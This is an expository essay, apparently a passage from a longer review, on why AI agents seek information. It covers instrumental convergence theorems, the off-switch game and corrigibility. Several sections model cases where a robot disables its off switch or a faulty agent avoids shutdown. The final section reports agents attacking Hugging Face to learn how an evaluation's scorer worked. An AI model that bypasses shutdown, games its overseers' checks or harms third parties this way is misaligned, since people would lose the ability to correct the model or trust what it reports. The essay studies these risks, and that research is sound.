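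Another approach is to remove the reward altogether. Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave Japanese macaques an unrewarded touchscreen game like hide-and-seek, in which two buttons made a puppet appear with different amounts of randomness in its position. The monkeys tended to choose the button that made the puppet's position moderately uncertain. They had no reward to look forward to, so this preference is better evidence of curiosity than a preference for news about food is.

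Another possibility is that the animals are following a rule that usually increases their reward. In the wild, a starling that learns early that no food is coming can leave and search elsewhere. In the laboratory it has to wait, but it may still follow the rule, like the agent that keeps reading the sign after someone locks the doors.

### Whether training could turn a means into an end

Information is useful to animals, and natural selection may have made them want it for itself. *Why do we seek information about the future?*, a preprint by Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), argues that people and animals value useless information because the value they place on it is a good estimate of the advantage that information brings in natural environments. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) similarly distinguishes the goal of survival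 and replication, which operates across generations, from the goals an animal pursues within its lifetime because they serve that one.

Something similar could happen to an artificial agent if its training never separated the means from the end. If every sign in training helps to find the prize, an agent that wants the prize and an agent that wants to read signs will earn the same reward, so training would not favour either one. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation if the agent ends up wanting to read signs. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes goal misgeneralisation as an agent pursuing something other than the training reward while remaining capable in the situations it trained on.

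A few useless signs in training would help, but perhaps not much. Suppose looking at a sign reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 and one sign in a hundred is useless. An agent that reads every sign then gets only 0.0005 less reward per round, on average, than one that skips the useless ones. This difference might take a very long time to affect what the agent learns. If half the signs were useless, the difference would be 0.025, or 50 times as large.

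Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, identify another route, through the reward itself. Designers often infer a reward function from people's choices, but people choose things partly for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues prove that a learning method can end up treating value as reward if it assumes that people judge each step only by its immediate reward, when they also judge it by the future reward it makes possible. An agent trained on the choices of people who read signs to find prizes could then be rewarded for reading signs.

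Their main example has a common state where the agent waits a long time, an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100. The cycle then earns about 0.97 per step. If the learned reward mistakenly gives the intermediate state 5, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while the cycle appears to earn only about 1.03. The agent stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The mistake does so much harm because the agent can stay in the intermediate state, which is only a means to the goal, for as long as it likes but can reach the goal only rarely. Reading a sign is often like this, because an agent can usually keep gathering information for longer than it can keep collecting prizes.

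These arguments and theorems don't show how often trained agents come to want information for itself. A brief search for direct tests from 2025 and 2026 found none, though some may exist. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) studies the questions that language models ask in conversation, but it measures the curiosity they express, not whether they would give anything up for an answer. Some agents in the last section seem to fail the price test, such as those that asked about irrelevant facts almost as often as relevant ones, or tested a file's format when running the code would have taken less effort. Those agents may have misjudged what the information was worth, so their behaviour doesn't show that they wanted it for itself.

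Researchers could run a direct test with the locked doors. They would train an agent with memory on reward alone, stop the training, show it that the doors no longer open, and vary the penalty for looking. Because its weights would be fixed, an agent that looks out of habit might keep looking indefinitely, so they would also need to tell it where the prize is and see whether it stops. Finally, they could offer it an unfamiliar source of useless information, such as the coin under the cup. Ajuwon and colleagues recommend a similar test for animals, arguing that a truly curious animal would seek many kinds of information, including some unrelated to food.

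## Whether agents with almost any goal will seek information

An agent that wants only the prize looks at the sign because the sign helps it find the prize. Agents with very different goals may have the same kind of reason to seek information. If nearly every goal gives an agent such a reason, we could predict that it will seek information even if we don't know what it wants.

### From drives to convergent goals

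Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to model and improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper's abstract doesn't list a separate drive for information, but an agent that models its own operation is learning about itself.

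In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more general form. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) quotes his definition of a convergent instrumental goal as one whose achievement makes an agent more likely to get what it ultimately wants, "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such goals. He also held that intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so we can't infer what an agent wants from how intelligent it is. Information is among the goals writers have since proposed as convergent.

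### Free information and randomly drawn goals

Tarsney proves a precise version of the claim by representing each situation by the lotteries the agent could bring about in it. A lottery gives a probability to every possible outcome. Suppose the outcomes at the two doors are leaving with the prize, opening an empty door and taking the exit. A sign with *q* = 0.8 adds two plans to those the agent already has.

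| Plan | Prize | Empty door | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door without looking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Take the exit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Open the door the sign points to | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Open the other door | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent can also choose between plans at random, which makes every mixture of these lotteries available.

The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know which outcomes it likes. Tarsney therefore draws the agent's utilities at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how probable an assignment is, every region of possible assignments must have nonzero probability, and the agent must almost surely care about something. If the agent is indifferent between two options, it picks one at random.

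The last premise is that free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries. As in Good's theorem, an agent that looks can still do what it would have done anyway. What follows depends on whether looking makes the set larger:

- In every case, a random agent is at least as likely to take free information as to refuse it.
- If looking adds at least one new lottery, the agent is more likely to look than not.
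- If the set grows in every direction, so that the old set lies wholly inside the new one, the agent looks with probability 1.

The proof of the second result starts with a lottery that is available only after looking. Some utility function ranks this lottery above every lottery available without looking, and so do all sufficiently similar utility functions. There is therefore a positive probability that the agent strictly prefers to look. In every other case it is indifferent and looks half the time.

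At the doors, looking at the sign adds new lotteries, but an agent that likes the exit best gains nothing from them. Suppose that each outcome's utility is independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent gains from looking if the exit's utility is below 0.8 times the better of the other two utilities plus 0.2 times the worse, which is true of 60 per cent of agents. The rest are indifferent to looking and half of them look, so 80 per cent of all agents look. Some of these agents want the empty door, so they do the opposite of what the sign indicates. Looking at the coin under the cup adds no lotteries, so only half of the agents look at it.

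Suppose three doors hide three different objects in random order and the agent has to open one. Without a map, it gets each object with probability one third. A free map lets it choose any object for certain, which expands the set in every direction, so every agent that isn't indifferent between all three objects wants the map. An agent that cares about only one of them would accept a risk of up to two thirds of getting nothing it values in exchange for the map.

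### Price, lost options and changing goals

Tarsney acknowledges that almost no information is free. The next table shows how many random agents, with utilities drawn as before, would still look at the doors if some utility were subtracted for looking.

| Price | Sign with *q* = 0.8 | Perfect sign |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.05 | 41% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 6% | 22% |
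| 0.3 | 0% | 9% |

Even a tiny penalty for looking reduces the proportion of agents that look at the first sign from 80 to 60 per cent, because every indifferent agent now refuses. Most agents refuse once the penalty exceeds about 0.024. The exact figures depend on the distribution from which we draw the utilities, but for almost any distribution, a large enough penalty shifts the majority from looking to refusing.

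Looking may also remove an option. If the exit closes while the agent reads the sign, neither set of lotteries contains the other, and the agent's likely choice depends on what kind of goals it has. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two 0 is hard to please, in Tarsney's phrase. It reads the sign two times in three, because two of the three outcomes are behind doors. An agent that gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third 0 is easy to please, and it keeps the exit open five times in six. Two times in three, the exit is one of the outcomes it likes. Otherwise it is equally happy with the prize and an empty door, so it picks at random whether to read the sign.

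Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations can predict what random agents will probably choose unless we know more about how their goals arise.

A reliable predictor can give an agent a reason to stay ignorant, as in Newcomb's problem. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) describes an agent that wants only paperclips and follows evidential decision theory. The agent expects to get no paperclips if it learns a prediction about its later choice, so it gives up 90 to avoid learning it and ends up with 9. If it could bind itself to a plan, it would get 99. Tarsney's model excludes such predictors by fixing the probability of every chance event in advance.

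The model also assumes that the agent is certain its goals won't change. Suppose an agent values the prize at 1, the exit at 0.6 and an empty door at 0, but its later self will swap the values of the prize and the empty door. Without the sign, the later self takes the exit. With the sign, it opens the door that the sign points away from, which has an expected utility of 0.2 by the agent's present values. The sign is therefore worth −0.4 to the agent now.

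Philosophers disagree about whether rational agents keep their goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend to keep them, at least in simple cases. Suppose an agent will choose between two results if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose the first if it changes them. Keeping its desires then leaves two possibilities open, and changing them leaves one. If its desires about these three possibilities are independent and have the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three.

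### How caring about the choice itself weakens the result

Tarsney says that some random agents are certain to seek more power, but Gallow finds only biases, mainly because Gallow lets an agent care about which choice it made as well as what it got. Getting an object with the map's help is then a different outcome from getting it without the map, and an agent may prefer not to know what is coming. The map no longer keeps every old lottery available, so Tarsney's proof doesn't apply.

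Gallow also draws desires at random, with the same average for every outcome and no connection between one outcome and another. Any two fixed plans are then equally likely to be the better one. But when there are more than two, a plan is more likely to be the best if it leaves less to chance. If the desires follow a normal distribution, a plan's expected utility varies from agent to agent in proportion to

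$$\lVert P \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P(W)^2}$$

where *P(W)* is the probability that the plan leads to outcome *W*. This is 1 for a plan that is sure to get a particular object and 0.577 for opening one of the three doors blindly. Opening a door blindly averages a like and a dislike together, so it is rarely either the best plan or the worst.

Gallow's random agents are also biased towards acts that leave them more choices later, and both biases favour the map. If each of the six outcomes has an independent utility between 0 and 1, as before, an agent takes the map when the best of three utilities exceeds the average of three others, which happens five times in six. Allowing agents to care about the choice itself therefore lowers the probability of taking the free map from 100 to 83 per cent.

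Gallow doubts that the bias against chance extends to cognitive enhancement, since an agent can't foresee what it will choose once it is cleverer. Information creates a similar uncertainty, because the agent doesn't know which door it will open until it reads the sign. This matters only to agents that care about which door they open, and those agents can ignore the sign.

The assumption that desires are unconnected is also doubtful. An agent that wants an object will probably want it about as much with the map as without. The more closely the two desires match, the closer we get to Tarsney's result.

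### What would help an agent and what it will pursue

Gallow's other objection is to Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to seek what would help them achieve their ends. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, an agent may have a use for a fact but no reason to find it out. The usual reply is that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

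*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) similarly distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of agents will probably pursue those things. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent might likewise leave someone's private letters unread, even though they contain something it would like to know.

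An expected utility maximiser's utility function covers everything it cares about, including such scruples, so letters it would be sorry to have read don't count as free information. This defends the theorem but makes it less useful for prediction, because we can't tell which information is free for an agent without knowing its values. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is no more likely to be averse to a kind of act than attracted to it. Agents would then still be biased towards seeking information, but we couldn't be certain that a particular agent would seek it.

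Thorstad is mainly concerned with power, and with theorems about how many goals lead agents to seek it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. "Most" is counted over the different ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. Thorstad objects that training doesn't assign values at random. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street and would hate to rob her. Someone could swap those two values on paper, but that doesn't mean he might easily have become a robber.

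The count also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. The example of the doors has the same weakness. Suppose the exit leads to a choice of ten trinkets, each with its own random utility. The proportion of agents that gain from the sign falls from 60 to 7 per cent, because the best of ten trinkets is usually better than anything behind the doors. If the agents regard the trinkets as nearly identical, the proportion returns to about 60 per cent.

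These objections weaken the claim about information less than the claim about power. Within the model, free information can't make any agent worse off, whatever its goals, so that part of the argument doesn't require counting. The objections do apply to figures for how many agents gain, such as 60 and 80 per cent, and to any prediction about the goals that training will produce.

Gallow also warns that a claim of this kind can become trivial. Free birthday candles are never a disadvantage either, but nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect them. Information differs from candles because a free sign makes many agents strictly better off, and some of them would give something up to see it. This is still much weaker than Thorstad's "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit", the claim that many agents would pursue something far enough to disempower humanity, and Tarsney's argument about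 information does not establish that claim.

### Which observations can matter in a particular design

A designer who knows roughly how an agent's decision works can ask the narrower question of whether a particular observation could have any value to that agent. Everitt, Carey and colleagues answer this in *Agent Incentives* (2021) with causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent observes before it decides, and every other arrow shows that one thing affects another.

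In the diagram for the doors, the prize's location has arrows to the sign and the reward. The choice of door also has an arrow to the reward, and the coin has no arrows. To test an observation, we add an arrow from it to the choice. We then check whether the observation could carry information about a reward that the choice affects, beyond what the agent already observes.

The sign passes because both it and the reward depend on where the prize is, while the coin fails because no path connects it to the reward. The sign also fails if the agent already sees the prize, since the agent would learn nothing more from it. If the doors are locked, no arrow runs from the choice to the reward, so no observation can help.

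For a diagram with a single decision, no test based only on the arrows can do better. If an observation fails, it has no value, whatever the probabilities and payoffs. If it passes, it has positive value for some probabilities and payoffs, but may not for the actual ones. For example, a sign with *q* = 0.6 passes, but it is worth nothing when the exit's payoff is 0.6. *Agent Incentives* also applies the test to a system that predicts students' university grades. In its example, the system has an incentive to use a student's high school but not their gender, because gender provides no useful information about the grade. The test covers only things that the decision doesn't affect, since an agent can't observe the effects of a decision before making it.

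*A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* (2013) shows how to use the arrows to also rank two observations when one is connected to the reward only through the other. The sign is connected to the reward only through the prize's location, so seeing the prize is worth at least as much as reading the sign.

If the agent makes several decisions, one useless observation can make another useless. Suppose an agent picks one of two lamps, labeled to show which is brighter, then uses it to read the sign and chooses a door. The labels matter because a brighter lamp makes the sign easier to read. But if someone will show the agent where the prize is before it chooses a door, the sign no longer matters. We can then delete the arrow from the sign to the choice of door. Without that arrow, the lamp has no effect on the reward, so the labels don't matter either.

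*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) repeats such deletions until no useless arrow remains. It proves that observing a chance event can have value exactly when the arrow for that observation remains. The result applies to "soluble" diagrams, in which the agent can work out its best decisions one at a time. Observing its own earlier decision is a special case, because the agent can sometimes follow a fixed rule instead of remembering what it decided. For example, an agent that needs to retrieve a key from its pocket doesn't need to remember which pocket it used if it can adopt the rule of always using the left one.

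### Conditions for seeking information as a means

These arguments and the earlier examples suggest that an agent that wants information only as a means will seek it only if five conditions hold. The agent needs an open choice that the information could change, enough time to use the information, and a way to remember it until then. The information must be worth more than what the agent gives up to get it, and the agent must trust itself to update correctly. Greater capability affects each condition differently.

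| Condition | How it can fail | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| An open choice | Both doors are locked, or the agent already knows which one to open | More options leave more to decide, but more knowledge settles choices in advance |
| Enough future | An untried arm has only two pulls left | Longer plans give information more uses |
| Memory | The agent forgets the sign before it reaches the doors | Better memory strengthens the motive |
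| A price below its worth | Looking costs 0.3 and is worth 0.2 | Faster searching may lower the price, but the agent's time may have better uses |
| Trust in its own updating | The agent has more than a one-in-three chance of following the sign backwards | More reliable updating strengthens the motive |

Of the conditions, capability most clearly weakens the first. The next table gives the value of a sign to an agent that already has some idea where the prize is and can take the exit for 0.6.

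| Probability that the prize is on the left | Value of the sign with *q* = 0.8 | Value of a perfect sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.032 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Above a probability of about 0.857, the first sign is worthless, because the agent would open the left door even if the sign pointed right. A capable agent may reach a probability that high just by reasoning better from evidence it already has.

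Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. The agent with the map has this power over the three objects. The agent can't add any lotteries to those it already has, so more information about the doors is worth nothing to it. Bostrom mentions that the sea squirt larva reaches a similar point. It swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

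Greater capability can also give an agent new things to find out. In an earlier example, a jammed door halved the value of the sign, so an agent that learns to free jammed doors has more reason to read signs. Whether a more capable agent seeks more information overall depends on whether its options grow faster than its knowledge, and none of these theorems settles that. An agent that knows everything about the doors may still be uncertain about its own objective.

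## When the information concerns the agent's objective or its overseers

An agent that knows where the prize is may not know whether the people it works for want it to open that door. If they can stop the agent, it can learn something about its objective from whether they stop it or let it continue. The agent can work out the value of this information the same way it valued the sign.

### The off switch as a source of information

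*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a person and a robot that aims to maximise the person's utility but is unsure what the person's utility function is. The robot is considering an action with utility *U* for the person. It can act at once and bypass the person, for instance by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The person knows whether the action is good but could not have written down a complete utility function for the robot in advance.

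Suppose *U* is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once has expected utility 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A person who never errs allows the action only when it is good, so waiting for their decision has expected utility 0.6. The person's decision is therefore worth 0.4 to the robot.

In general, the robot's incentive to wait is

$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action with utility *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that Δ is never negative if the person is faultless, and that it is positive if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They describe the reasoning as exactly analogous to the theorem that free information cannot have negative value.

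The robot gains from waiting only if the person's decision depends on *U*. If lightning switched the robot off half the time instead, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only 0.1, so the robot would do better to act at once, which is worth 0.2. The robot also has to be able to learn. If it could learn nothing more about its objective, it could replace its uncertainty with the average utility of 0.2 and behave exactly the same.

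An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Uncertainty about the world is not enough to make it corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a "no-go" result for agents that are unsure of the state of a POMDP but maximise a fixed reward function. In its set-up, shutdown means zero reward forever, and some states that people consider catastrophic have a positive reward. The agent can also tamper with its reward, replacing every later reward with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary one. An agent that cares only about this reward function has no reason to choose shutdown when it could keep receiving reward.

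### People who make mistakes

If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting has an expected utility of

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

Waiting is worth more than the 0.2 from acting only if *e* is below 0.4. If the robot gives the action a probability *p* above one half of being good, waiting is worth *p* − *e* and acting is worth 2*p* − 1, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.99, the limit is 0.01, so a robot that is 99 per cent sure will act without waiting for anyone who is wrong more than one time in a hundred.

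Waiting can be worse than acting because the robot gives up the decision when it waits. Good's theorem assumes that an agent can read an unreliable sign and then ignore it. If the robot could hear the person's verdict and then decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening to someone who is often wrong. But the person would then be an adviser without a working off switch.

A robot that is certain about *U* should defer only to a faultless person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

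The limit depends on what is at stake. If the bad outcome were −10 instead of −1, the robot that is 99 per cent sure would tolerate an error rate of up to about 9 per cent. People may also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the person allows the action at

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where the *e* in the formula is the base of natural logarithms and a higher β means a less reliable person. With β = 2.47, the person is wrong 40 per cent of the time when *U* is 1 or −1, but only 1.7 per cent of the time when it is 10 or −10. This helps the case for deference, but it is an assumption about people, who can also make serious mistakes about serious matters.

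In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has, so a designer can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty makes the robot more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes a fine balance between a robot that is too sure to accept correction and one that asks too often to be useful.

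*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a robot that estimates a person's utilities from what the person communicates. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. If the person's rationality is limited, uncertainty is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone. The paper advises against building such systems on models that don't account for their own uncertainty.

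Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ever overrule a person. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate in which Smitha Milli and colleagues defended this approach to corrigibility and Ryan Carey criticised it. A robot with correct beliefs about its objective can expect to do better by overruling a person who is likely to be wrong, but an observer may be unable to distinguish it from a robot with mistaken beliefs.

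### When the agent has nothing left to ask

Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) object that deference of this kind ends once the agent has learned all it can, which is known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure what people want can study them as well as wait for their permission, and their permission becomes less valuable to it as it learns.

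Suppose the robot observes the person's behaviour before proposing the action. Each observation independently indicates whether the action is good, and is right 80 per cent of the time. The person makes the wrong decision about the off switch 5 per cent of the time.

| Favourable observations | Probability that the action is good | Expected utility of acting | Expected utility of waiting | Choice |
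|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.807 | Wait |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.91 | Act |
| 3 | 0.990 | 0.979 | 0.940 | Act |

After two favourable observations, the robot has more to lose from a mistaken shutdown than it could gain from the person's judgement.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has other sources of information, it may have an incentive to disable its off switch before it knows what the person wants, learn from those sources and then decide. Suppose the person is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the robot could read a perfect record of their preferences. Waiting is then worth 0.5, while disabling the switch and reading the record is worth 0.6.

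One reply is that a robot in this position no longer needs correcting. If it has learned what the person wants and its beliefs are accurate, still being able to stop it would on average leave the person worse off by their own standards. On this view, a robot that stops deferring is a problem only if it has learned the wrong thing.

One objection is that an AI may be uncertain about parts of its objective but have no doubt about the part that is wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the dispute between MIRI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research group led by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. It describes an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences and plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour, so it has a reason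 to ask people. But if it has no doubt about the paperclips, no answer will make it reconsider them.

### When the model of the objective is wrong

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) makes this objection precise. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's reward function while trying to maximise it.

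In Carey's example, an agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. One agent in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty agent has the right probabilities for θ and can learn from the person's recommendations. But it values the risky action at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1, so nothing it could learn about θ would change its choice, and the recommendations have no decision value for it.

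In 5 per cent of cases the agent is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2. The person would therefore be better off without the agent.

An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it. If the designers instead hard-code the agent to shut down when told to, the person can order it to take the safe action and shut it down if it starts to take the risky one. Nine in ten agents are sound and then earn 1 each, while the faulty one earns 0, so the average is 0.9. But the faulty agent will avoid the point where the person could stop it if it can.

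Carey considers rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown. A large enough reward makes the faulty agent shut down, but it makes the sound agents shut down too, so nobody benefits. If the reward instead equals what the agent expects to get by continuing, the outcome depends on trivial details. The agent leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its total reward, and avoids it if doing so would slightly increase that total, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

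Earlier theorems don't cover these cases, because they assume that the agent has correct beliefs about its objective. In the first example, if a programming error makes the robot certain that the action is good, Bayes' rule can never raise the probability that it is bad above zero, so the robot will treat every attempt to stop it as a mistake. It will act, which has an expected utility of 0.2, although waiting for a person who never errs would give 0.6.

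Milli and colleagues proposed a check for such errors. The agent follows the person's orders for a trial period, then tests whether its model would have predicted those orders. If the model fails the test, the agent continues to obey. Carey replied that a different error could defeat this check. For example, an agent might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one, and always perform the bad one when it tries to do either. It would predict the person's orders perfectly and then do the wrong thing for as long as it runs.

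Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that designers could verify and that would work even if the rest of the system had serious errors. The agent would also need a reason to keep the module and no reason to disable it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within the CIRL framework but does not show how to build one. In such a system, uncertainty about the objective would give a well-built agent a reason to accept correction, and the module would be a safeguard in case the agent was built badly.

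### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows the payoff if the code runs. Otherwise, the payoff is 0.

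| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and stop it on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy for the pair has the assistant bypass the off switch half the time, even though both have the same goal and the person is perfectly rational.

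The person's decision is more useful under this policy because they can infer from the assistant's waiting that the code is modern. If the assistant could tell the person which type of code it had, it could always wait, and the average payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, the assistant can always wait when it can communicate everything it has observed. It can also always wait if the person already knows everything it knows. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait.

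Between these extremes, giving people more information can make an assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best assistant always waits, and the average payoff is 1. If the person sees the full number, the average payoff rises to 4/3, but the best assistant runs one type of code without asking. Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send a few more messages, can also reduce deference.

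More information still can't lower the best payoff the pair could achieve, as Good's theorem would suggest. But this assumes that the person draws the right conclusion when the assistant waits. If the person ignores what the waiting reveals, extra information can lower the payoff, and the assistant may do better by keeping the person less informed. Garber and colleagues compare this with a result by Scott Emmons and colleagues on assistance games, in which an AI tries to maximise a person's payoff while uncertain about what that payoff is. If the person can't see everything, the AI may have an incentive to interfere with what the person observes.

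Garber and colleagues argue that bypassing the switch can be a problem even when the assistant does it only to increase a payoff that both sides share. The payoff function may leave out part of what the person wants, so an assistant that maximises it may still be doing something the person would want to stop. They don't know how often examples like theirs arise in practice. Their model also has only one round and assumes that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. A robot that is 99 per cent sure gains only 0.01 by asking even a faultless person, so it won't ask if doing so reduces the payoff by more than that.

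### Exploration that the agent may not survive

An agent can also learn about its objective by trying actions and observing its reward, which is dangerous if some mistakes are permanent. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents guaranteed to learn optimal behaviour eventually. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best possible from its current position.

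An agent guaranteed to become optimal in every computable environment must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it tries some sequence a limited number of times and then stops. Some computable environment looks identical up to that point, but one more try there would lead to the maximum reward forever. The agent would never discover this, so it would not be optimal there. Because the guarantee covers every computable environment, the agent has to try again however unlikely the reward is.

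If a sequence of actions destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε each time the agent tries it, the agent's chance of surviving *n* separate tries is at most (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. With ε = 0.01, this is 37 per cent after 100 tries and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent is certain either to be destroyed or to lose the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of power before it could no longer harm itself.

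The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time, such as BayesExp, which alternates between seeking reward and seeking information. The result doesn't establish when the disaster will happen, and a designer can avoid it by giving up the optimality guarantee. One of the authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never be sure he wasn't missing something. A Bayes-optimal agent can make the same choice, as the discounting agent did when it gave up on an untried arm after one failure.

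As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. At each step, Mentee either takes the action it expects to bring the most reward or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choices, either about the environment or about how the mentor behaves. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its probability of deferring falls to zero. This probability falls because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty and so can't keep gaining substantial information forever.

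Mentee was tested on a 10-by-10 grid in which some squares were traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps.

Mentee's safety depends on its mentor, who may lead it into a trap by failing to recognise a danger. Mentee may also generalise badly and destroy itself while pursuing reward. It defers in order to learn, so its deference fades for much the same reason as the robot's in the off-switch game. Neither design gives people lasting control over an agent that believes it has nothing more to learn from them.

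### Learning how the overseers check

Learning what overseers want is different from learning how they check the agent's work. Suppose an agent can't complete a task, but one of two false answers would pass the check, and each is equally likely to be the one that passes. If the agent gets 1 for passing, finding out which answer passes is worth 0.5. If it gets 1 only for completing the task, the same information is worth nothing.

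METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

We would expect this from agents that wanted a high score and had reason to think that knowing more about the scorer would help. Many had tasks that faults in the evaluation made impossible, so they had few other ways to pass. The case is evidence that trained agents can seek information about their overseers' checks without permission and in ways that harm other people. We can't tell from it how common such behaviour is, or whether the agents would still have wanted the information if it had been useless to them.

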